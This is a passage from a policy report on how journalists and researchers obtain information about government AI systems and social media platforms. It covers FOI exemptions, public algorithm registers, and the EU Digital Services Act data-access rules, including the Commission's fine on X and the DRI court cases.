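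The ruling helps AI vendors, since it is much easier for a firm to show that it keeps its test reports private, as almost any firm can, than to show that a competitor would gain from learning a fraud model's error rate. But the ruling did not settle how the foreseeable-harm rule of 2016 applies to business information. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that an agency can withhold such information only if it foresees that disclosure would harm the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied it. That brings back part of the old test, at least in the states that court covers.

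British law gives requesters a better chance here, because officials must weigh commercial harm against the public interest. The legal scholar Ronald Capaldi has proposed clarifying the US exemption so that agencies can't use it to hide contractors' procedures for AI that handles FOIA requests, according to the Brechner Center's *Study* (2025).

Exemptions for policy advice protect discussions between officials before a decision. For AI, they can cover emails in which staff argued about whether to buy a system, or a draft that warned about its errors. The exemptions exist for a good reason, since officials may stop writing frank warnings if they expect to read them in a newspaper. In Britain, however, once the government has decided on a policy, the exemption for policy formulation no longer covers the statistics that informed the decision. A requester may therefore get the error rates from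 a trial even if the advice based on them stays secret.

Sometimes the public can't tell why an authority refused a request. In October 2025 the ICO itself refused a request for its guidance and correspondence on using AI to answer FOI requests. Its published entry gives the outcome but no reason (ICO, 2025).

Governments often cite law enforcement exemptions because so many of their algorithms are used to look for wrongdoing. *Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (2024), a study of US public records laws and technologies such as licence plate readers and gunshot detectors, found that officials regularly rely on exemptions, often the one for law enforcement. They usually argue, as Rotterdam did, that disclosure would help people game the system. According to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*, the Dutch social affairs ministry made the same argument to withhold the risk indicators in SyRI, a system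 that combined government databases to find possible fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked.

The argument for secrecy is stronger for some details than for others. A tax cheat who learned that an office checks only claims above a certain amount could keep claims below it. Releasing the overall share of accusations that were false would not help that person.

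Military AI is the hardest to study through information requests. American agencies can withhold properly classified records, and sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists. Judges can review these decisions but usually defer to the agency. In Britain, the exemption for information from or about the intelligence agencies is absolute. Some of this secrecy is clearly justified, since an enemy could exploit details of how a targeting system fails.

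But secrecy also leaves the public dependent on leaks and unnamed officials for basic facts. According to Wall Street Journal reports cited in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with Palantir, to help with the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An FOI requester who hadn't already heard about that use would probably not have known to ask for records of it.

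### What the documents leave open

Even a successful request rarely shows whether a system works, because a manual describes what staff are supposed to do and source code shows what a program can do. For example, someone who had read only Rotterdam's code might have wrongly concluded that the city used its bias script to test the model.

Performance reports are more useful, but they often leave out the most important comparison, which is with choosing people at random. Rotterdam's showed that the model was only 50% more accurate at finding fraud than random selection. If random checks found fraud in 20 of every 100 people (an invented figure), the model's choices would find it in 30, and the other 70 would be investigated for nothing. A city could use that comparison to debate whether the model is worthwhile.

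The reports did not break accuracy down by group. Braun and colleagues showed that women got higher scores than otherwise identical men, but they could not tell whether investigators found fraud more or less often among the women they checked. They would have needed the outcomes of the investigations alongside the scores, and the city refused to release those outcomes on privacy grounds. The reporters also had only the training data to test on, which did not represent all of Rotterdam's welfare recipients.

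FOI requests also cannot obtain records that were never made. The model was trained on data about people the city had already investigated, so nobody knew how much fraud there was among those it had never checked. The best way to find out is to investigate a random sample and compare the results with those for people the model picks. If the agency never did this, a researcher has to persuade the agency to run the test or get permission to run it.

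### Do public registers help?

Several governments now publish lists of the AI systems or algorithms they use. These lists address a basic weakness of FOI, that people can't request records about a system they have never heard of. They also move work from the requester to the agency. How much the lists help depends on which systems agencies leave out and what they have to reveal about the rest.

| Register | Latest count | Who publishes | Main gaps |
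|---|---|---|---|
| UK algorithmic transparency records | 125 records, April 2026 | Central departments and some of their agencies | Most of the wider public sector; exempt details |
| US federal AI inventories | 3,611 uses, 2025 inventory | Federal agencies | Defense Department, intelligence agencies; missing risk information |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | 1,421 descriptions, April 2026 | 513 organisations had joined by June 2026 | Algorithms that agencies have yet to describe |
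| EU database of high-risk AI | Main duties start in December 2027 | Providers, and public bodies that use high-risk systems | Military uses; police and border entries are not public |

Britain launched its recording standard in 2021, but few bodies used it until 2024, when the government made it mandatory for central departments through policy rather than law. A year later there were only 59 records, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The government then pledged to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool within the rules that departments had identified by March of that year. It met the target, and the total had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus*, an undated private compilation,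 has 136 records from 73 public bodies.

That target was easier to meet than it sounds, because it left out the many public bodies attached to departments and covered only tools that departments had identified themselves. Councils and other parts of the wider public sector make many decisions about individuals, but they are only encouraged to take part. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows exemptions for law enforcement, commercial interests and the risk that people will game a tool. FOI requests are refused on much the same grounds, so the register is least likely to help where requests already fail.

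The American inventories are much larger. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published the latest one on 14 April 2026. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 of the entries were in use or on trial. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the total number of entries rose 105% from the year before, while Brookings puts the increase at 69%. The first figure starts from a 2024 total of 1,757 and the second apparently from 2,133, a number that appears in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. Part of the rise probably reflects clearer reporting rules rather than more AI.

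The written rules for reporting AI use are fairly strict. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB tells agencies to include systems they bought as well as those they built, and to name the vendor. Agencies may withhold only the details that FOIA would let them withhold, and may not do so to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of the law. They may list 20 common uses together, such as drafting documents or transcribing meetings.

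The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit an inventory, and other agencies can leave out AI that is part of a national security system. The Defense Department still has to publish summaries of any waivers it grants from the government's AI safeguards. The Justice Department listed 315 entries for 2025 and acknowledged withholding some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Brookings says the inventories don't account for AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that President Trump set up in 2025.

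The most serious gap concerns systems that agencies class as high-impact, meaning that their output is the principal basis for an important decision or action. The 2025 inventory listed 445 of these. Agencies must report whether they tested such a system before using it, whether anyone independent reviewed it, and whether people can appeal. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required information. The label also depends on the agency's judgement. Brookings found 32 systems that had counted as affecting people's rights or safety in 2024 but were not classed as high-impact in 2025. Nine of them were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department.

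Even a complete entry would include little about a system's performance. Several of the questions are multiple choice, so an agency can report that it tested a system without giving the result. An investigator can still use that answer to request the test report, knowing that it should exist.

The Dutch Algorithm Register grew slowly under political pressure. It opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms and had 291 by February 2024, when most municipalities had published nothing, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024). Members of parliament complained repeatedly, and the government told parliament that ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The register's *Dashboard* (2026) suggests that the deadline had an effect, since the register gained 81 descriptions in December 2025, more than in any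 other month between August 2025 and April 2026.

An agency's own count of its algorithms is more revealing than the number of register entries, which doesn't show how many are missing. In 2025 the Dutch finance ministry reported that the tax office had 84 algorithms in the second of its two priority categories. The office had dealt with 39 of them, which led to 35 published entries. It combined some algorithms into one entry, so even a finished register won't have one entry for each algorithm.

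A duty to publish may achieve little if nobody checks compliance. Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, University of Sydney researchers found that many statements were hard to find or contained little information, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* notes that there is no penalty for failing to comply and no central list of which agencies have published a statement. In the United States, Congress's auditor, the GAO, checked agencies' AI inventories and recommended that fifteen agencies update theirs to include required information.

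The EU's database will have a firmer legal basis, because the AI Act requires companies to register most high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people for welfare benefits or jobs, and requires public authorities to register their use of them. But an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. A provider that decides its system falls under an exception to the high-risk rules will still have to register it, though with less information than the original Act required, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. This requirement is valuable because it lets outsiders see where companies have exempted themselves.

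Under the EU's AI Act, systems for law enforcement, migration and border control will go into a section of the database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. The Act does not cover AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

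## What happened when the EU required platforms to share public data?

Social media companies don't have to answer freedom of information requests, so for years researchers depended on whatever data the companies chose to offer. Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data that is publicly visible on their services. The companies still decide which applications to approve, and X, formerly Twitter, rejected almost all applicants.

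### Access by permission

Some early voluntary schemes were generous. Twitter let academics collect ten million posts a month for free through its API. CrowdTangle, a tool that Facebook bought in 2016, showed journalists and researchers which public posts were spreading fastest, and the results sometimes embarrassed Facebook. But the companies could end these schemes whenever they liked. Twitter withdrew its free academic access in 2023, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, closed CrowdTangle in 2024, according to Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026).

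Other schemes were partnerships. Facebook and a group of academics set up Social Science One in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a researcher had passed data about millions of Facebook users to a political consultancy. Academics were to choose the projects and Facebook was to supply the data. The main dataset, about links people had shared, took almost two years to arrive. After Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, noticed that the data didn't match a report Facebook had published, Facebook admitted in 2021 that it had mistakenly left out about half of its American users.

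For the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with 17 outside academics on experiments that changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote in the journal Science in 2023 that the research was trustworthy but that the arrangement was not a model for future studies. He called it "independence by permission" because the project could happen only if Meta allowed it.

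### How the public-data route works

The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act* calls Article 40 of the DSA "a significant shift" from these unregulated arrangements. Article 40(12) provides for researchers' access to data that is publicly accessible on a platform, in real time where technically possible. It applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, so it covers a chatbot such as ChatGPT only if the Commission has designated it.

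Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask for no more than they need. They may use the data only for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. They apply to the company, which must provide access "without undue delay". A national regulator vets researchers who want internal data, under a separate route in force since October 2025.

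A right to public data matters because researchers may need more of it than anyone can copy by hand. Someone studying a network of fake accounts, for example, may need hundreds of thousands of posts. To collect that many, researchers need either an API or permission to scrape, which means using a program to collect data from web pages automatically. Most platforms have responded to the law by offering a research API.

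Jaursch, Ohme and Klinger (2024) reported that by April 2024 the Commission had asked 17 platforms and search engines how they were complying. They credited some companies with good first steps but found that researchers still faced significant hurdles. Some platforms asked to see draft publications before release, a kind of control that evaluators of AI labs also complain about.

### How X handled applications

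On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for failures on researcher access, and the rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and a poor advertising archive. The Commission addressed the decision to Elon Musk personally as well as to X's companies.

The Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives, which regards the DSA as a censorship law, published a partly redacted copy of the Commission's decision to fine X in January 2026. The Commission released its own version in May, as MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* reported. The decision draws on X's internal documents and on interviews and exchanges with more than 20 researchers and experts, so it is much better evidence than applicants' complaints alone.

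X had to share public data from 28 August 2023, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). For more than two months, it had no application process. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that researchers could either buy access for up to $5,000 a month or write to an email address that X had not publicised, and that X approved nobody who applied by email. X's free service allowed 1,500 posts a month, far too few for most research. X introduced an application form in November 2023 but approved no one until 26 January 2024, five months after the duty began.

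The Commission accused X of four failures:

1. It interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly.
2. Its review process did not meet the law's basic standards.
3. It gave successful applicants too little data for too short a time.
4. It banned them from collecting public data independently, including by scraping.

The Commission upheld all of these complaints except the one about how long access lasted (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

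X's acceptance rate was 4.7% in May 2024. Most of the other acceptance figures in the leaked copy are blacked out, so it's unclear whether this was typical. Bad applications are unlikely to explain the low rate, given how X handled applications. X told the Commission about only three employees who assessed them, all part-time, and gave no sign that they knew much about current research methods. They often asked an applicant for more information on one point and then rejected the application on a different one. X sometimes took more than a month to reply, but gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions. Its refusals didn't include enough detail for anyone to contest them.

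Successful applicants received a million posts a month for six months. X sold the same package for $5,000 a month, and Twitter had once given academics ten times as many posts a month for free.

### What the Commission settled

The decision is also the fullest official interpretation of the public-data route so far. The Commission sided with researchers on most of the disputed points.

| Question | X's position | The Commission's answer |
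|---|---|---|
| Cost | Rejected applicants could pay for the API | Charging researchers unlawfully restricts access, particularly if there is no free alternative |
| Affiliation | Applicants needed to belong to a research organisation | Only the internal-data route requires this |
| Location | Applicants outside the EU were ineligible, on data protection grounds | The research must concern risks in the EU, but the researcher can be anywhere |
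| Topic | Research had to be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU | Research may cover other countries if this helps to explain risks in the EU |
| Scraping | The terms of service banned it | A platform can't ban eligible researchers from scraping public data |

The disagreement about topics came from the word "solely" in the law. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American researcher who collects posts about elections in several countries, some in the EU, to study foreign influence campaigns. X would have objected that some of the data concerned non-EU countries, and that the project looked at how bad actors used X rather than how X worked. The Commission replied that "solely" limits what researchers do with the data, not which posts they may collect, and that how people use a platform is relevant to systemic risk. X's reading would have made many comparative studies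 impossible, since researchers can't know which posts will matter for Europe before collecting them.

The ruling on scraping may prove the most useful, because it lets researchers collect data without applying first. The Commission said that making eligible researchers wait for permission could be an undue delay. But X may still block the account or internet address of someone who scrapes without asking. They would then have to show X that they meet the legal conditions and ask it to lift the block.

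The Commission did not say where a researcher should go to challenge an unfounded refusal, or how closely a publication has to stick to European risks. The answers it did give could all change, because X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. According to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's case, arguing that the Commission was trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission said it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine in court. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has also asked to intervene.

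### X's plan to comply

X had 90 working days from the decision to fix its advertising archive and researcher access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. It risked daily penalties if it missed the deadline. The Commission found X's first proposals inadequate but accepted a revised plan on 15 July 2026.

X promised to screen researchers' applications faster and with fewer unnecessary questions, to provide free access to "appropriate volumes" of data, and to state in its terms that eligible researchers are not contractually prohibited from scraping public data. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to make these changes, followed by an external audit. X must follow any recommendations the auditor makes.

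The national regulators, who advise the Commission through the European Board for Digital Services, gave their opinion on 15 June. They considered some of the measures adequate but judged the plan as a whole insufficient because of the arrangements for the audit. The Commission approved it anyway, after clarifying several points that X has to consider. MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) notes that X also remains under enhanced supervision.

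The regulators had reason to focus on the audit, because the public has few other ways to find out whether X keeps its promises. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, complains that the Commission disclosed little about the new screening process. X committed to ensuring that eligible researchers "are not excluded in error", which Samuel reads as implying that its earlier refusals were honest mistakes. In a tracker where researchers share their correspondence with platforms, none of the recorded applicants to X got direct access. Volunteers with bad experiences may be more likely to contribute to the tracker, but the Commission's findings support the same conclusion.

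X has promised to stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape, but the promise doesn't cover technical measures, so X could still block every scraper, including those the law protects.

The six months end in mid-January 2027, so it is too early to judge the results. The cases against Meta and TikTok are at an earlier stage. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both had breached the same duty through burdensome procedures and tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. Meta has since made binding commitments on another part of that investigation. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA*, published on 30 November 2026, covers how users report illegal content and contest moderation decisions, and doesn't mention researchers.

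### Going to court in Berlin

The Commission reached a decision more than two years after X's duty to share public data began. Researchers who study an election can't wait that long. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit in Berlin, therefore tried to enforce the right itself.

DRI first asked X for data in April 2024, for a study of political debate before elections in EU countries. X kept asking questions without deciding. In January 2025 DRI made a second request, about Germany's federal election, and set a deadline of one week. When X still hadn't decided, DRI went to the Berlin Regional Court with the help of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German non-profit that brings test cases. On 6 February, without first hearing X's side, the court ordered the company to hand over the data.

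X objected to the order and to the judge, who had once spent three months of legal training at GFF. The court removed the judge from the case. After a hearing in May it lifted the order, because DRI had waited too long to claim the matter was urgent, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. By then the election was over and DRI had received no data. DRI and GFF had to pay the costs. The court's only conclusion that helped them was that researchers could sue X in Germany instead of Ireland, where X has its European headquarters.

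German courts expect anyone seeking an urgent order to apply within a month or two of learning about the problem. A platform can use up that time by repeatedly asking questions about a request for data without ever refusing it. So for its next project, on the Hungarian election of April 2026, DRI gave X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. A different judge at the regional court then ruled that German courts had no jurisdiction after all, and DRI appealed.

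On 17 February 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Berlin ruled for DRI and ordered X to provide its public data through the API, without quotas, until 30 June. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) describe the court's reasoning in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. They work for DRI and GFF, so they have an interest in presenting the ruling as important.

The court treated the refusal of data as a tort, a civil wrong for which people can often sue where the harm occurs. It also held that the public-data route gives researchers an individual right that they can enforce themselves. It rejected X's arguments that only individual people could be researchers and that DRI was in any case an activist organisation with political aims. X had also called DRI's data protection measures insufficient without saying why, but the court found that DRI had adequately described how it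 would restrict access to the data and keep it secure.

The judgment is final, according to *Data access under the DSA* by Hausfeld, the law firm that represented DRI. Other courts in Germany and the rest of the EU don't have to follow it, although German courts often follow higher courts in practice.

The case shows that private lawsuits can work much faster than the Commission, at least for researchers with a firm deadline and good lawyers. An upcoming election makes it easy to prove urgency. Someone studying how a platform affects teenagers over several years would find that harder, because a judge might say the project can wait for an ordinary trial. Cost is another obstacle. DRI had GFF's support in its first case and still lost. Suing in Ireland would have been even riskier, since litigation there is expensive and the loser can face a large bill.

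### What approved researchers receive

Researchers who win access may still get incomplete data. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), Luka Bekavac and Simon Mayer of the University of St. Gallen measured how much is missing from Instagram's and TikTok's research tools by comparing what the tools provided with what the two services had shown to ordinary users.

The researchers set up one test account on Instagram and one on TikTok, and had both accounts concentrate on political content. The Instagram account browsed the Explore feed from July to November 2024, around the US presidential election. The TikTok account browsed the For You feed in January and February 2025, around the German election. Software saved every post the accounts received, more than 4,000 in all, along with all the data that came with each post. Between March and June 2025, the researchers looked for the same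 posts in the official research tools. On TikTok they could search by each video's identification number. Meta's tool uses different identification numbers from Instagram, so they had to match posts by other means and check unclear cases by hand.

They concluded that researchers could get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. They also counted data fields, which are items of information about a post, such as its number of views or a label on it. For available posts, the tools provided 17% of the fields on TikTok and 42% on Instagram.

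Half of the Instagram posts were missing, mostly because Meta let researchers download posts only from accounts with a minimum number of followers. Meta has lowered that minimum twice.

| Minimum followers | When Meta applied it | Share of posts in the test feed from smaller accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Until November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | From November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | From November 2025 | 2.47% |

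So the figure of 49.35% no longer describes Meta's tool, although Bekavac and Palmieri still quoted it in July 2026, in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, without giving the lower figures. Meta deserves some credit for the improvement. But by setting the threshold for "publicly accessible" at 25,000 followers, Meta excluded almost half of what its own algorithm had recommended to the test account, which shows how much power a company has when it defines the term itself.

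TikTok has no such threshold, though it does leave out posts by users under 18. Its main problem was that posts disappeared. When the researchers checked the TikTok posts again on 4 March, about 77% were still online, close to the 75% available to researchers. This suggests that most of TikTok's gap came from posts that were no longer online, not from posts that TikTok was withholding. Political posts disappeared more than twice as often as others, and only 54% of them were still online. Depending on the date of the check, between 32% and 42% of the missing posts had already been played more than 100,000 times.

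Losses like these can badly distort a study. Suppose 10 of every 100 posts about an election are false, and the platform removes eight of those ten. A researcher who collects the posts a month later finds two false ones among the remaining 92, or about 2%, although 10% of the original posts were false. The researcher might conclude that there was little misinformation about the election. The platform's moderators may have done a good job, but nobody outside the company could tell how many people had seen the false posts before the platform removed them. Both companies also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available.

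New posts can take up to two days to appear in TikTok's tool, and posts from new accounts can take up to four days to appear in Meta's. Instagram Stories vanish after 24 hours, so researchers can't get them, and live broadcasts are also unavailable. The test accounts didn't collect these formats, so the audit doesn't show how much of people's viewing they make up.

The missing fields matter because they contain clues about what the platform did with a post. The TikTok figure comes from an earlier comparison in 2023, which found 32 fields in the research tool and 186 in the browser version of TikTok. Bekavac and Mayer made the same comparison for one Instagram post and found 100 of 236 fields in the research tool. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record fact-checks, warnings and limits on sharing, but the researchers had to guess at the meaning because Meta doesn't document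 them. Many of the others may be useless, so a percentage of fields is a rough measure. The lack of any moderation signals is still a real gap, because researchers can study what users did but learn very little about the company's actions.

Quotas reduce the usable data further. Meta lets researchers make up to 1,000 queries and collect up to 500,000 comments in any seven days. One post in the Instagram or TikTok feeds had about 3.2 million comments, and collecting that many at Meta's rate would take more than six weeks. Researchers must also analyze the data on computer systems that the companies run or approve, where they often need permission to use their own code.

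The percentages come from only two accounts, both focused on politics, during two elections. Platforms may moderate more strictly during elections, so the losses could be smaller in an ordinary month or for other subjects. The kinds of loss are more certain than their size, because most kinds follow from the companies' written rules.

### Why the approval rate isn't enough

Approval rates are popular because they are easy to count, and X's 4.7% was a clear sign of trouble. But a high rate would prove much less because, as Bekavac and Palmieri point out, a platform could accept every eligible researcher within days, charge nothing, and still deliver data with all these gaps.

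X's promises mostly concern the application process. Its plan doesn't define "appropriate volumes" of data or mention which posts and fields researchers will be able to see. If the auditor checks only that X has a working form, free access and new terms of service, X could pass while its data remains as patchy as Instagram's was. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare the API's data with what users see, as they did with the other two services. They also have some reason to worry about the choice of auditor, because X hired a different firm after receiving the only critical report in the first round of the DSA's yearly audits.

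A comparison like this depends on scraping, because researchers can't use an official tool to find out what it leaves out. In 2021, Giglietto caught Facebook's mistake only because another source of figures happened to exist.

### Privacy and security

The platforms argue that wider access would put users at risk. TikTok warned, in response to the preliminary findings, that looser safeguards could put the DSA in conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied any breach and said it had improved its tools. X told the Commission that it had legitimate reasons not to allow indiscriminate scraping.

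These concerns have a basis. A researcher passed on the Facebook data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and spammers and fraudsters also use scrapers. Public posts can reveal someone's health, religion or politics, especially when a program collects thousands of them and links them.

X's version of the argument was weak, however, because X sold equivalent data to anyone who could pay $5,000 a month. It is hard to see why the same posts would be too sensitive to share with researchers who must meet legal conditions on security and confidentiality. Other companies also sell social media data to corporate customers. When X cited data protection to refuse researchers outside the EU, the Commission answered that X was responsible for making any transfer comply with the GDPR.

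The privacy argument is much stronger for deleted posts. Someone who takes down an embarrassing photo has a good reason to want it gone from researchers' files too. But deleting all removed posts from those files also erases a false claim that three million people saw before a moderator removed it. Bekavac and Mayer want all posts that a platform recommended to strangers to stay available, even after removal. A narrower rule might be fairer, such as keeping widely seen posts in a secure research environment but letting private individuals' deletions stand.

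Platforms could also address security worries about scraping without banning it. Approved researchers could use registered accounts or internet addresses, which the platform would let in while blocking other scrapers. This would bring back some of the dependence on permission that the Commission wanted to avoid, unless platforms had to register every eligible researcher promptly.

### Lawsuits and other pressure on researchers

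Some companies have threatened or sued the people who study them. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, ended a project that monitored Instagram with the help of volunteers after Facebook threatened it with legal action. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical reports about hate speech on the service, and accused it of unlawful scraping. A federal judge in California dismissed the case the next year, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. A small organisation can spend a lot of money and time defending itself even if the lawsuit fails.

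Governments are now applying pressure as well. The House Judiciary Committee has published documents without redacting the names of European disinformation researchers, some of them linked to DRI. The United States has also imposed sanctions on some people and organisations involved in enforcing the DSA. In the Berlin case, X's lawyers argued that DRI's research was itself a way to interfere with elections.

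A European ruling in favour of scraping can stop X from enforcing its terms of service against an eligible researcher in the EU, but it doesn't bind American courts and can't help a researcher whose name a congressional committee has published.

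## Why has access to platforms' internal data been so slow?

Researchers can learn little from public posts about how a platform chooses what people see or what its moderators do, so they need records from inside the company. The DSA's internal-data route, Article 40(4), lets them request these records, and a national regulator, not the company, decides whether they qualify. That should prevent a repeat of X's mass rejections. The route opened in late October 2025, but regulators had approved no requests by mid-September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference speech by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute.

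The route could give researchers access to a lot of internal data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, lists examples of what they can request, including the posts that individual users saw, the data behind recommendations, the results of experiments with new features, and archives of content that moderators acted on.

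### From application to delivery

Applicants must meet seven conditions. They have to:

1. belong to a research organisation;
2. be independent of commercial interests;
3. disclose their funding;
4. be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
5. show that they need the data, and for as long as they ask;
6. study systemic risks in the EU and what companies do about them;
7. commit to publishing their results free of charge.

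Civil society groups can count as research organisations if they do scientific research in support of a public-interest mission, according to *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a set of answers from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. A freelance journalist who isn't affiliated with a research organisation can use only the public-data route.

Researchers apply through an online portal that the Commission runs, with a separate application for each platform. Every EU country has a regulator for the DSA, called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply to their own country's regulator, which gives an initial opinion and passes the application on, or directly to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base. Either way, the regulator in the company's country decides. If it approves the application, it sends the company an order, which the law calls a "reasoned request".

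| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application, including any initial opinion | Regulator in the company's country | 80 working days from submission; extendable |
| Ask for changes to the order | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on those changes | Regulator in the company's country | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and start | Company and regulator | 20 working days |
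| Mediate | Company, regulator and anyone they invite | 40 working days at most |
| Give access | Company | The date in the order |

If a company used every step and each took its full time, almost eight months would pass between the application and the end of mediation. The first 80 working days alone are four times as long as British and American agencies normally get to answer an FOI request. The rules also let the regulator take longer, with no maximum, if it gives the researcher its reasons and a new date.

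The company can ask for changes only if it doesn't have access to the data, or if sharing the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. Under the regulation, commercial concerns can justify changing how researchers get the data, for example by adding security measures, but they don't automatically justify a refusal. On paper, these rules are much tougher on claims of trade secrecy than the American FOI exemption.

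Mediation can delay access, but the regulator may decline to take part, and its decision stands if the two sides don't reach an agreement. The company pays for the mediation, and either side can go to court at any time.

The regulator can have the company send researchers the data or require them to work in a secure research environment, which the company or a third party may run. The company must supply the documentation that researchers need to understand the data. Unless the regulator's order says so, the company may not ban standard analysis tools or make researchers delete data. Those rules would resolve two of the main complaints about the platforms' tools for public data.

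Coimisiún na Meán also tells researchers that they may not share the data with colleagues outside the approved team or with peer reviewers. Researchers must submit a new application to add a team member, extend their access or use the same data in a second project.

### Few applications and no approvals

Before the route opened, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had reason to expect many applications. Of the 116 researchers who answered its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), most of them at universities, 103 intended to apply within a year. Together they expected to submit 602 applications, 448 of them in the first six months, including 317 for services based in Ireland. Many had good reason to want a new route. Of the 27 respondents who had used a platform's own access programme, only two had received all the data they asked for, and nine had received none.

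By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is about a ninth of what this one group of researchers had planned for the first six months.

Applying for data takes far more work than answering a survey. When the Irish regulator asked about barriers, 58% of respondents named funding and 47% the application process. Some 43% worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from researching the platforms. Only 16% had full funding for their planned applications.

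Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) write in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* that researchers often need access to data before they can win a competitive grant, but without a grant they lack the time and legal support to get the data. The group, which had worked with regulators in a pilot supported by the European Research Council, expected the first requests to be slow.

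In May 2026 no researcher had yet obtained access. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported a Commission official as saying that the regulators were getting closer after a difficult start. An application from 19 May would have reached its 80th working day around 10 September, so decisions on all 49 applications were due by the time Weller spoke on 16 September, unless a regulator had extended the deadline. It isn't clear how many had been refused and how many were still waiting.

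### The rejected request for TikTok data

The best-documented refusal is the one described in *If at first you don't succeed*, where Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi explain what they asked for and where they think they went wrong. Goanta is a legal scholar and Iamnitchi a computer scientist, both at Dutch universities. With another computer scientist, they wanted to study how money shaped political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election, when hidden influencer marketing and political live streams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks.

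Some of the data they requested, such as posts with particular hashtags or from particular accounts, was public but hard to collect because of problems with TikTok's research tool. The rest was internal: records of how people shared posts outside TikTok, content that users had reported, and the company's guidelines on enforcing its community standards. With these they hoped to measure the risks from paid political content, check how openly people disclosed it, and see how TikTok applied its own rules.

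The team looked well prepared. Two of its members had taken part in the European Research Council's pilot, and their security plans followed the same standards as their successful grant applications. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days.

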